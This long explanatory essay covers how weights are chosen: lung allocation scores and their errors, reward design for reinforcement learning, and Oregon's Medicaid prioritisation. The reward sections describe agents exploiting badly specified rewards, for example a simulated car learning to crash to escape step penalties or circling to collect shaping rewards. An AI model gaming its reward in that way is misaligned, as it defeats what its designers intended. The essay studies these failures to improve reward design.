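Both numbers of days forecast survival over one year, so neither can exceed 365. Multiplying the second by 2 makes urgency count twice as much as survival after the operation. The rules made that weight explicit but had no weight for distance relative to need. A patient with a score of 90 who was 251 miles away ranked behind a patient with a score of 30 just inside the first zone.

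In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (2021), Stewart, Wood and colleagues looked for the weights that would most closely reproduce these rankings. They fitted a logit model to 6,466 rankings for adult donors from 2018, with an average of 402 patients in each, as if the computer's rankings were a person's choices. In their model, each point of the lung allocation score adds 0.040 and each mile of distance subtracts 0.007. A patient's blood type adds 1.008 if it is identical to the donor's and subtracts 1.008 if it is only compatible. Children under 12 lose 1.601, because the rules offered adult lungs to older patients first.

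On these figures, being 143 miles closer offsets a difference of 25 points in medical need. The model's rankings had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the real ones, but they couldn't match exactly, because a constant penalty per mile can't reproduce the old rules' sudden jump at 250 miles. For example, two patients might have the same blood type as the donor, one with a medical need score of 50 who is 200 miles away and the other with a score of 90 who is 251 miles away. The model gives them total scores of 1.608 and 2.851, so the sicker patient comes first, whereas the old rules would have put the closer patient first.

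To rank the attributes by importance, Stewart and colleagues compared the best and worst values of each one in the data. Distance ran from 0 to 4,415 miles, a difference worth 30.9 points. The full ranges of the other three attributes were worth about 7.5 points together, so proximity had 81 per cent of the total. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that figure but warns that 4,415 miles might be an infeasible distance in practice. Shorter ranges give proximity a much smaller share in the same model:

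| Farthest distance in the comparison (nautical miles) | Points for proximity | Proximity's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.8 | 19% |
| 500 | 3.5 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 7.0 | 48% |
| 4,415 | 30.9 | 81% |

Within 250 miles, medical need counts for about twice as much as proximity, and the two count equally at about 550 miles. The exchange rate of 143 miles for 25 points is the same in every row, so it describes the old rules better than any of the percentages.

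### What 196 people wanted

In the summer of 2020, OPTN invited anyone interested to compare attributes in pairs, and used the analytic hierarchy process to turn the answers into weights. Of the 196 people who took part, 44 per cent were transplant hospital professionals and 31 per cent were patients. They spent an average of eight minutes on 16 comparisons, or about half a minute on each. Alcorn reminded the lung committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey and asked it to read the participants' comments alongside the numbers.

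The table compares the weights inferred from the old rules, the committee's answers, the community's answers and the weights that OPTN adopted. "Biology" means how hard it is to find a compatible donor.

| Attribute | Old rules | Committee | Community | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% |
| Biology | 5% | 19% | 18% | 15% |
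| Age | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Having donated an organ | none | 9% | 11% | 5% |
| Proximity or ease of placement | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

Alcorn's report gives the committee's weight on biology as 10 per cent, but the committee's column then adds up to only 91. The correct figure is almost certainly 19, which would bring the total to 100. It would also fit the report's statement that the committee gave 54 per cent of the weight to equity, because the other two equity attributes, age and having donated an organ, account for 35. The community column adds up to 98, which rounding can explain.

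The old 81 per cent for proximity and the community's 10 per cent measure different things, so the fall does not necessarily show that the public rejected geography. The first figure depends on a comparison with a hospital 4,415 miles away. For the second, participants judged how important proximity should be, and people tend to answer that kind of question with little regard to the range of distances involved. The rows for age and biology also changed meaning. For adult lungs, the old 4 per cent for age favoured adults, while the community's 22 per cent favoured children. Biology covered only blood type in the old rules, but the community exercise added height and antibodies that would attack a donor's organ.

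The community column gives six groups of participants equal weight, so hospital professionals have a sixth of the influence although they made up 44 per cent of the participants. The weighting matters because the groups disagreed. Hospital professionals were the only group to put urgency first. Staff of the organisations that recover donor organs put people who had once donated an organ first, while every other group put them last or second to last.

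The groups also differed on how to balance urgency against survival after a transplant. The old score gave urgency 67 per cent of the weight and survival the rest. Hospital professionals wanted urgency to have 56 per cent, and the general public wanted 36. Suppose one patient can expect to live 200 days of the next year without a transplant and 250 with one, and another can expect 300 and 340. The first is ahead by 100 days on urgency and behind by 90 on survival, so the first ranks higher only if urgency has more than about 47 per cent of the weight. That patient would therefore get priority under the hospital professionals' weights but not under the public's.

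Several participants objected to the question. One wrote that a year of survival was too short a test, and another would have voted differently if asked about longer-term outcomes. The adopted score counts survival over five years, so the community gave its 19 per cent to a different attribute from the one that now has a weight of 25.

### From answers to a formula

*Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2023) describes how a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran OPTN's operations, used simulation and optimisation to show the committee how different weights would affect patients. The committee then picked weights that the team had highlighted in its analysis, rather than simply adopting anyone's answers.

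The committee also studied simulations by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses national transplant data. The simulations gave ease of placement 10, 15 or 20 per cent of the weight, and weighted urgency either the same as survival or twice as much. One member remarked that mortality fell greatly with either ratio, according to the June meeting summary (OPTN, 2021). The committee chose 10 per cent for ease of placement and equal weights for urgency and survival. Its own answers had favoured urgency by 27 to 10, so the final ratio is much closer to the community's.

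### The blood type error

The new score took effect on 9 March 2023. One of its aims was to help patients who are hard to match, including those with blood type O. Type O patients can safely receive only type O lungs, which patients of every other blood type can also receive. The old rules had protected type O patients indirectly by ranking identical blood types ahead of compatible ones. The new score replaced that rule with points for being hard to match.

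Blood type had a weight of 5 points out of 100, but type O patients got less than half a point. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, explains the conversion. If x is the share of donors whose blood type rules them out for a patient, the curve works out as

rating = (100^x − 1) / 99

The committee chose a steep curve to give most of the points to patients with very few possible donors. It used the same curve for antibodies, which can rule out nearly every donor. Blood type never rules out more than about half of donors, and at x = 0.5 the rating is only 0.091. Multiplied by 5, that gave type O patients 0.455 points. Type A patients got 0.046, so the two types were about 0.4 points apart.

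The committee had considered giving type O patients more points, but SRTR's simulations predicted that these patients' transplant rate would rise under every option. Extra points therefore seemed likely to disadvantage other patients.

Lungs went to 308 type O patients in the three months before the change and 276 in the three months after it, while transplants increased for every other blood type. A drop of 32 could be chance, but type O patients' share of all transplants also fell from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent, about four times the standard error. They still made up about half of the waiting list. They had been no sicker than other patients when they joined the list, but were sicker by the time they got lungs.

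SRTR staff then found that their simulation had mistakenly let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so the extra type O transplants it predicted included many that no surgeon would perform.

The committee kept the weight of 5 and changed the curve. It stretched the scale so that type O patients would get the full 5 points, and made the curve less steep, which gave type B patients 2.24 points and type A patients 0.30. MIT researchers tested the new scale on a corrected simulator. OPTN allowed only two weeks for public comment and put the change into effect on 27 September 2023.

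*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared transplant rates before and after the correction, adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals. Before the correction, type O patients received transplants at 0.40 times the rate of type A patients. Afterwards, their rate rose by 29 per cent, to 0.52 times the same type A baseline. Type O patients therefore still waited longer than type A patients, even with the full 5 points.

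Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start, holding the total number of transplants fixed:

| | Change in transplants | Change in deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Type O | +57.8 | −4.6 |
| Type A | −48.5 | +4.1 |
| Type B | −9.5 | +0.7 |

Estimated deaths totaled 104.5 under the original points and 104.6 under the corrected ones. The analysis was exploratory and used observational data, but it suggests that the correction spread the risk of dying more evenly without reducing it overall, so the case for the correction has to be about fairness.

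Better elicitation could not have prevented the error. The committee already wanted to help type O patients, and the community had asked for even more weight on biology. Both had to rely on a forecast of the weights' effects, and the forecast was wrong. OPTN caught the error within months because the committee had decided in advance to monitor transplants by blood type. If the committee had monitored only the total, it would have seen an increase. The published shares imply about 670 transplants in the three months before the change and 780 in the three months after.

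The rest of the score has done better. ConsultantLive's *Lung Transplant Waitlist Outcomes Improved After 2023 Allocation System Change* (2025) reports on a conference study that found better outcomes on the waiting list, especially for the sickest patients. Shin and colleagues say OPTN's two-year review found that short-term survival after transplant was similar before and after the 2023 change. They criticise the score for using height, which they consider an imprecise proxy for lung size.

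### Choosing outcomes instead of weights

OPTN's researchers tried to give committee members more direct control over the results of kidney allocation. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) describes how they cut the time needed to simulate a year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. They simulated 50,000 policies, which would have taken more than 34 years at the old speed. Committee members could explore the simulated results on an interactive website, and the researchers highlighted four policies that balanced the goals differently.

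Members could then discuss patients instead of percentages. Slides from SRTR describe a 2023 discussion of patients whose antibodies rule out almost every donor. The committee would accept slightly fewer transplants for patients incompatible with 99.5 to 99.9 per cent of donors, if this brought their access in line with other patients'. But it insisted that access for those above 99.9 per cent not fall below its simulated level under the existing policy. Few people could express this limit as a weight, and a linear score might not be able to represent it.

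Judging outcomes also avoids some of the errors people make with weights. Committee members don't have to remember that a weight of 5 on a steep curve may be worth only half a point, or that proximity's share depends on the farthest hospital in the data. If two sets of weights lead to the same transplants for the same patients, the committee can ignore how they differ.

But a choice among outcomes still involves weights. A committee member who prefers a policy with ten fewer deaths and 50 miles more travel has put a minimum value on each life in miles. The method also depends heavily on the simulator. The lung committee, too, relied on simulated outcomes when it decided to leave type O patients with half a point.

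A large search can make simulation errors worse. Suppose 1,000 policies would all lead to the same number of deaths, but the simulator's estimate for each is typically off by five in either direction. If the errors are independent, the policy that looks best will appear to save about 16 lives, though it would save none. Faster simulation makes it easier to retest the leading policies, which helps with random error, but a mistake in the model would recur in every test.

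People may also change their behaviour once a policy is in force. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that organ allocation is a game in which hospitals, doctors and the organisations that recover organs all respond strategically to new rules. A simulator that copies their past decisions will miss these responses.

Asking people about outcomes still seems better, provided that someone checks the simulator against real transplants and the committee can see the resulting weights. Kidney patients have not yet tested the idea. OPTN's work on points-based policies for other organs had stalled by November 2025, when its Board discussed "unpausing" it.

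### The dispute over distance

At the same meeting, the Board changed the lung weights against the advice of its lung committee. The Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, had found that more organs were going to patients out of turn, and that the rise coincided with the new lung score. An organisation placing lungs overrides the score when it skips patients on the list, often to save time. One committee member calculated that working through the first 20 patients in order could take at least 11 hours. The agency hoped that giving distance more weight would put fewer hospitals near the top of each list, so staff would have less reason to skip patients.

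The committee met on 17 November to consider three new scales for distance. In the simulations, one of them, combined with a weight of 15 per cent, cut the typical journey by about 100 miles. It also slightly increased deaths on the waiting list, though the increase was within the simulation's margin of error. Members pointed out that out-of-turn placements were already falling, and they worried about children and short patients. Twelve members voted for no change while they monitored the trend (OPTN, 2025). When asked which option they would choose if they had to, nine picked the 15 per cent weight and three abstained.

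Three days later the Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on distance to 15 per cent as an emergency measure, according to the minutes from OPTN (2025). The change took effect in May 2026. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* shows that every other weight shrank in proportion, so urgency and survival are now worth 23.6 points each instead of 25, and blood type 4.7 instead of 5. The 5-point increase, together with the smaller weight on urgency, raised the weight on distance from 40 to 64 per cent of the weight on urgency.

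The two sides disagreed about whether distance was causing the skipping, and about who should decide. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that the Board had acted without communicating clearly with the public or engaging patients, and despite the committee's unanimous opposition. LifeLink of Georgia, which recovers organs from donors, accepted that the final decision belonged to the Board. In its public comment, it asked the Board to explain why it had departed from its experts' advice.

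The emergency measure expires after twelve months unless the Board adopts or replaces it, so monitoring is again important. An agency official told the committee that useful data would be available in about two months. That may be long enough to see whether staff skip fewer patients, but not whether more patients die. In the first 201 days that Lyden and colleagues studied, 92 patients died on the list or became too ill for a transplant, which is about 28 in two months. Chance alone would typically move that number by about five, so a 20 per cent rise could easily go unnoticed, and even a full year of data might not be enough to detect it. The blood type error was noticed sooner because OPTN was counting transplants, which are far more common than deaths. Problems are likely to show up earlier this time too in transplant rates for children, short patients and those with type O blood, and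 in how sick these patients are when they get lungs.

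## What goes wrong when people write reward functions for learning systems?

The lung score ranks the patients who are on the waiting list, whereas a reinforcement learning program searches many possible behaviours for the one that scores highest. If its reward function overvalues an odd behaviour, a capable program is likely to find it, even if nobody had considered it.

Researchers call such a program an agent. At each time step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. It tries to maximise the total reward over an episode, called the return:

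return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count than earlier ones; if γ is 1, all rewards count equally. The episode ends when the agent meets a terminal condition, after which it collects no more rewards or penalties. An agent with only penalties ahead therefore scores better if it ends the episode early.

### A car that scores better by crashing

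A designer who wants a car to arrive quickly might set a reward of −1 for each step, 50 for arriving, and −20 for a crash, which ends the episode. If the destination is 100 steps away and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), driving there totals 50 − 100 = −50 and crashing at once totals −20, so an agent that maximises this function will learn to crash.

The step cost works as intended on short trips. With 60 steps to go, continuing to drive earns a total of −10, which is better than crashing. The fault appears only when the destination is more than 70 steps away, so a designer who tested the car only on short trips would miss it.

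| Change | Driving on (100 steps) | Crashing at once | Driving on scores better for trips of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50 | −20 | under 70 steps |
| Crash penalty of 200 | −50 | −200 | under 250 steps |
| Arrival reward of 150 | 50 | −20 | under 170 steps |
| Step cost of 0.1 | 40 | −20 | under 700 steps |
| Step costs continue after a crash | −50 | −120 | any length within the time limit |

In the last row, the designer changes the terminal condition. A crashed car keeps receiving a penalty of 1 per step until a time limit, here 100 steps, so crashing no longer lets it avoid those penalties. Changing the numbers would only change the distance at which the fault appears.

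The discount factor γ and the length of a time step also affect the result. With the original rewards and γ = 0.9, driving on and staying parked forever both total about −10, because a reward 100 steps away counts for almost nothing. This removes the gain from crashing, but also almost all the gain from arriving. If γ is 1 and engineers halve the length of a step without changing the rewards, the same trip takes 200 steps and driving on totals −150.

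*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes the same fault in published work on self-driving cars. When an obstacle blocks the road, the penalties for waiting can add up to more than the penalty for a collision, so the car may drive into the obstacle.

### Checking rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of which they examined closely. One check is to find two outcomes that nearly everyone would rank the same way and see whether the function ranks them that way too. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

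A stricter check asks how much risk a function accepts. Suppose a completed trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. If p is the chance of completing the trip, driving and parking score the same when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. The function therefore favours driving over parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. If people would accept at most one crash in 10,000 trips, the crash penalty has to be 99,990.

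Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions would have approved a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate that legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 do. The functions come from research projects done in 2021 or earlier, one of them on a racing game, so the figures are weak evidence about cars on the road today.

One argument for a small crash penalty is that an agent that still drives badly may respond to a large one by learning never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

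At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which adds rewards for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying near the centre of the lane. But such behaviour doesn't always help. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Shaping can also create loopholes. If a car gets a reward of 1 for each metre it moves towards its goal and loses nothing for moving away, it can drive in circles and collect the reward on every lap.

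A safer kind of shaping gives each state a potential Φ, such as a number that rises as the car nears its goal, and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step. With γ = 1, a car that drives in a circle ends at the potential it started from, so the added rewards cancel out. In tasks that end, every terminal state needs the same potential. Otherwise a car that crashed halfway would keep the reward for the distance it had covered.

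Other checks find only possible faults. A reward function may leave out something people care about, or count it twice, as when it penalises both collisions and repair costs. A paper may also describe the problem incompletely. Only one of the ten papers fully specified the reward function, discount factor, terminal conditions and length of a time step, all of which can change what the agent learns.

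Some of these faults were still common three years later. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine papers whose reward functions ignored passengers' comfort. Many others gave every collision the same penalty, whether the car touched an obstacle at low speed or hit a pedestrian at high speed. One alternative multiplies the penalty by the square of the speed plus 0.5, so doubling a high speed almost quadruples the penalty.

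### How experts design rewards

Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error, adjusting the rewards until the agent behaved well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reported that 22 of 24 surveyed practitioners did the same, and tested how well the method works.

Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was hungry unless it had just eaten, and it couldn't eat while thirsty. At each step it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim was for the agent to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty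 or not.

Booth and colleagues then calculated the best possible behaviour under each person's rewards, which shows whether the rewards describe the task, regardless of how well the agent learns. Of the 30 sets of rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

One participant set the reward at −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. Under these rewards, the best policy was to stay at the water and never eat. Staying there gives 0.3 a step for being hungry but not thirsty, or up to 60 over the episode, and avoids long thirsty walks that give −1 a step.

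The participant had rated how good each state was, as 83 per cent of the experts did at some point. Only 30 per cent of the experts mentioned that rewards add up over time. The designer of the crashing car could make the same mistake, because a crash is obviously worse than one more step on the road but not necessarily worse than 100 more steps.

A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step would have described the task exactly. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 per cent of participants added other rewards.

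Trial and error can also fit a reward function too closely to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues retested the functions of 22 participants who had tried more than one and whose final choice worked in the easier layouts. For 15 of them, a rejected function did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, for example, a participant's final rewards scored 1,031, while an earlier set scored 138,092. This test is fairly easy to fail, because only one rejected function has to beat the final one, and with only one of the three algorithms. It is more worrying that 16 of the 30 experts misdescribed the task, because a better algorithm would only learn the wrong behaviour more effectively.

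The researchers also ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them did the task. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. A designer who tunes rewards under one setting may therefore have to start again under another. The study used a single toy task, and it isn't clear how far the figures apply to larger ones.

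### Can non-experts do it?

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared two ways for ordinary people to tell a machine what to do. A goal lists facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the door". A reward function gives points for taking certain actions when certain facts are true.

Fifteen people recruited online watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video they wrote a goal and a reward function that would produce the same behaviour. Another 15 people saw a goal or a reward function and picked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce.

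| Task | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 18% | 47% |
| Writing, with videos showing when facts became false | 73% | 67% |
| Writing, with points for facts only | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behaviour | 93% | 91% |

Participants in the main study did poorly with goals largely because they mistakenly listed facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it had put down by the end. When new videos made these changes easier to see, five more participants did about equally well with goals and rewards. In the third version, another 15 people gave points for facts without having to consider actions, and the two methods tied.

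Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts handle rewards about as well as goals. Participants still strongly preferred goals, and in the main study they found writing rewards more demanding and took about 80 per cent longer to do it.

The non-experts' 47 per cent happens to match the experts' success rate in Booth and colleagues' study, but the tasks were very different. A non-expert's rewards had to reproduce one behaviour the person had just watched, in a world without chance events, while the experts' rewards had to work wherever the food and water were.

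People were much better at predicting behaviour from rewards than at writing rewards to produce it. The gap is partly due to the format, since picking one of three videos is easier than filling in a table of points. The result still supports showing designers what their numbers lead to, as OPTN did when it let committee members explore simulated kidney policies.

### Scoring agreement with a person's rankings

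A designer can also compare a reward function with people's judgements before training an agent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some behaviours, and a computer ranks the same behaviours by total reward. If P pairs are in the same order in both rankings and Q pairs are in opposite orders, with no ties, then

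coefficient = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. When there are ties, a larger denominator accounts for them.

Their example uses the same driving scores as before: 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option completes the trip nine times in ten and otherwise crashes, so it averages 4. The reward function ranks this option above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

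Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners choose between pairs of reward functions for the task with food and water. Participants picked the one that produced better agents 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent with it. However, the researchers had generated the "expert" ranking from the task's true score. Real rankings contain mistakes, and the researchers warn that these could cause the coefficient to mislead designers.

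In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners the harder task of choosing eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft, guided by a person's choices between pairs of video clips. Everyone could see the total reward their weights gave to each clip, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's weights landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but a benefit is plausible because it is hard to tell from 15 pairs of totals whether a change of weights has helped overall.

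Participants still adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also had a computer learn the reward function from people's choices by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. For each pair, the computer calculates

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two behaviours, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the result responds to the difference. The result always lies between −1 and 1, which limits the influence of any one answer. In the usual method, based on the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that contradicts a lead of 100 points adds about 100 to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. With the new method it adds at most 2.

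The researchers prove that, as α grows, random errors in the answers don't change which reward function is best, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The kidney study's error rates of 12 to 14 per cent on contested pairs would meet that condition. A consistent bias might not, because someone who always misjudges a certain kind of behaviour will usually give wrong answers about it.

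Any such score still has two weaknesses. It counts all pairs equally, so a reward function could match a person's ranking on 99 of 100 pairs, score 0.98, and still rank a fatal crash above a short delay. It also covers only the behaviours that somebody ranked. If all of those took place on dry roads, even a perfect score does not show that the reward function would match the person's rankings on wet roads.

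### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer who has only dry roads in mind may write a function that works well on them and gives no thought to rain. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a machine should treat the function as evidence of what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in view. They assume that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in those situations:

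P(written function | true function) ∝ e^(βV)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the written function produces in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The machine uses Bayes' rule to infer the true function from the written one.

Suppose a robot will cross a garden, and its designer can either penalise grass or ignore it. If grass is bad, ignoring it lowers the value of the robot's route in training from 10 to 7. If grass is harmless, penalising it causes a needless detour and lowers the value from 10 to 8. With β = 1, the designer writes the penalty about 95 per cent of the time if grass is bad and 12 per cent of the time if it is harmless. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for the two cases and finds the penalty in its reward function, it should assign a probability of about 89 per cent to grass being bad.

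Suppose the robot meets lava, which was absent from training. A penalty for lava would not have changed any training route, so the lack of a penalty is no evidence that lava is harmless. The robot should be as uncertain about lava as it was before it was given the reward function.

That uncertainty doesn't automatically make the robot careful. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the robot's reward and reaching the target adds 20. A short route takes five steps and crosses one patch of the unknown terrain, while a long route takes nine steps and avoids it. The robot assigns equal probability to the patch being worth −50, 0 or 50.

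| True value of the patch | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | −35 | 11 |
| 0 | 15 | 11 |
| 50 | 65 | 11 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the short route, as it would if it read the reward function literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the long one. In their simulations, this kept robots off the lava much more often than literal reading did, even when the robots had no sensor category for lava. It worked less well when software first sorted all terrain into familiar types and the designer assigned rewards to those types. Such rewards are not a weighted sum of the raw sensor readings, so the robot had to find a weighted sum that would explain the designer's intended behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it.

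This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises. If the patch were gold worth 50 points, the robot would give up 54 points by taking the long route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer about unfamiliar terrain instead of always avoiding it, which seems the better use of the method when the robot can wait for an answer.

The method also takes a lot of computation. To judge how likely a designer was to write one reward function, the robot has to compare it with others the designer could have written and work out the best behaviour under each. The researchers approximated this calculation with samples, and their examples were small grids with linear reward functions. The robot can't recover the true function unless that function is among the possibilities it considers.

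In Booth and colleagues' experiment, many experts wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and failed in others. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, make use of this by having people write a separate reward function for each training environment. A computer then infers which underlying rewards would explain them all. In studies with a grid and a robot arm, people needed 51 per cent less time on average than when they wrote one function for every environment. In new environments, the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was 70 per cent smaller. The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, so that people had fewer trade-offs to consider at once.

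### When should the weights enter?

Even when people know exactly what weights they want, training a system on those weights may not be the best way to use them. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with software that looks for disease in chest X-rays. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than raising a false alarm, so engineers often make missed cases count more during training.

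The researchers trained one set of models with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1 against other classes. They trained another set without the weights and applied the same ratio to the finished predictions. If there are only two classes and the model gives pneumonia a probability of q, the adjusted prediction is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

This is above one half whenever q is above 1 per cent, so the software flags even fairly unlikely cases.

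Autor and colleagues judged both sets by the weighted loss, which penalises errors on pneumonia 99 times as heavily. Training without the weights and applying them afterwards did better in all five runs and after every epoch, or pass through the training data. The results for other conditions were similar but mostly weaker:

| Condition weighted 99 to 1 | Average loss, weights in training | Average loss, weights applied afterwards |
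|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 |

Lower loss didn't always lead to better decisions. When the researchers scored the final classifications instead of the probabilities, applying the weights afterwards improved the score by about 6 per cent for pneumonia and 2 per cent for collapsed lung, but made no difference on average for the other two.

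The researchers' explanation is that a model has to learn to tell X-rays apart as well as choose what to predict, and heavy weights reduce the incentive to learn the difference. Suppose a model gives a group of X-rays a 50 per cent chance of pneumonia. With more training, it could split the group into two halves, one with a 90 per cent chance and one with 10 per cent. Without weights, the split cuts the average loss by 53 per cent, from 0.69 to 0.33. With weights of 99 to 1, the best prediction is already 99 per cent before the split, and afterwards it is 99.9 per cent for one half and 92 per cent for the other. The loss then falls by only 31 per cent, from 2.80 to 1.94.

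Autor and colleagues note that weighting can also strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so it might help where the early stages of learning are very easy. In their experiments, training with the weights did worse than adding them at a later stage, but the experiments don't isolate weaker incentives as the cause. Leaving the weights out altogether did worse still, so the models did need people's judgment of how bad each error is.

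Applying weights afterwards also makes them easier to revise. A hospital that changed its ratio from 99 to 50 could recalculate the predictions without retraining the model, and would then flag cases above about 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

The result concerns classifiers, which produce probabilities that people can reweight. Autor and colleagues did not study systems that make a series of decisions. A reinforcement learning agent usually learns how to act directly from its rewards, which also influence where it goes and what it observes. If a designer removed the crash penalty during training, the car would learn to drive as if crashes didn't matter, and the designer would have no probabilities to correct afterwards. The approach would suit an agent that separately learned what its actions lead to, like the warehouse robot that estimated the chance of each outcome and left its operator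 to decide how much each was worth.

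## Should a moral intuition change the reward function or give way to it?

Nobody defends a reward function that leads a car to crash on purpose. It is harder to choose between a function and people's intuition when the function follows a principle they accept, such as getting the most health from a fixed budget, but gives a result that seems wrong to them. Their intuition, a judgement about the particular case, may reflect something the function leaves out, or it may be a mistake that the function avoids. Oregon faced this choice in 1990, when it ranked medical treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes.

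### Oregon's list

In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped Medicaid from paying for organ transplants. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died without the bone marrow transplant he needed. The case shocked the state, according to *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011). But John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was president of the state senate, argued against paying for a few transplants while thousands of people had no access to basic care. In 1989 he got the legislature to pass a law that would open Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line. To make this affordable, a commission would rank treatments by importance, and the legislature would decide how far down the list Medicaid would pay.

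The commission's first method divided the cost of each treatment by the health it was likely to produce:

cost per healthy year = cost / (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

Quality of life ran from 0 for death to 1 for good health. Doctors estimated the outcomes, and 1,001 Oregonians rated symptoms and disabilities in a telephone survey. In 1991 the physician David Hadorn published the figures for several treatments in the medical journal *JAMA*, including these two:

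| Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality of life | Years | Cost per healthy year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth cap | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | $119 |
| Surgery for appendicitis | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $123 |

The cap ranked slightly higher because it produced slightly more health for the same money. About 150 caps cost as much as one operation and together produce 48 healthy years, compared with 47 from the operation. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) reported that treatments for thumb-sucking and acute headaches also ranked much higher than treatment for cystic fibrosis.

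In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, DiPrete and Coffman, two of the plan's officials, recall that the list conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, doctor or not. The commission dropped the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories, putting those that prevent death and restore full health at the top. Effectiveness and cost now mattered only within a category. The commissioners then moved individual treatments "by hand" where the order still looked wrong.

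The federal government rejected this version in 1992. Its lawyers thought the telephone survey might have introduced prejudice against people with disabilities. The commission removed the survey results and had a computer sort the treatments by whether they prevented death and by cost. It then moved about 75 per cent of the lines by hand, according to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*. The plan began in February 1994.

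The commission later wrote a new formula, in use since 2008, which the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* sets out:

score = category weight × sum of impact ratings × effectiveness × need for treatment

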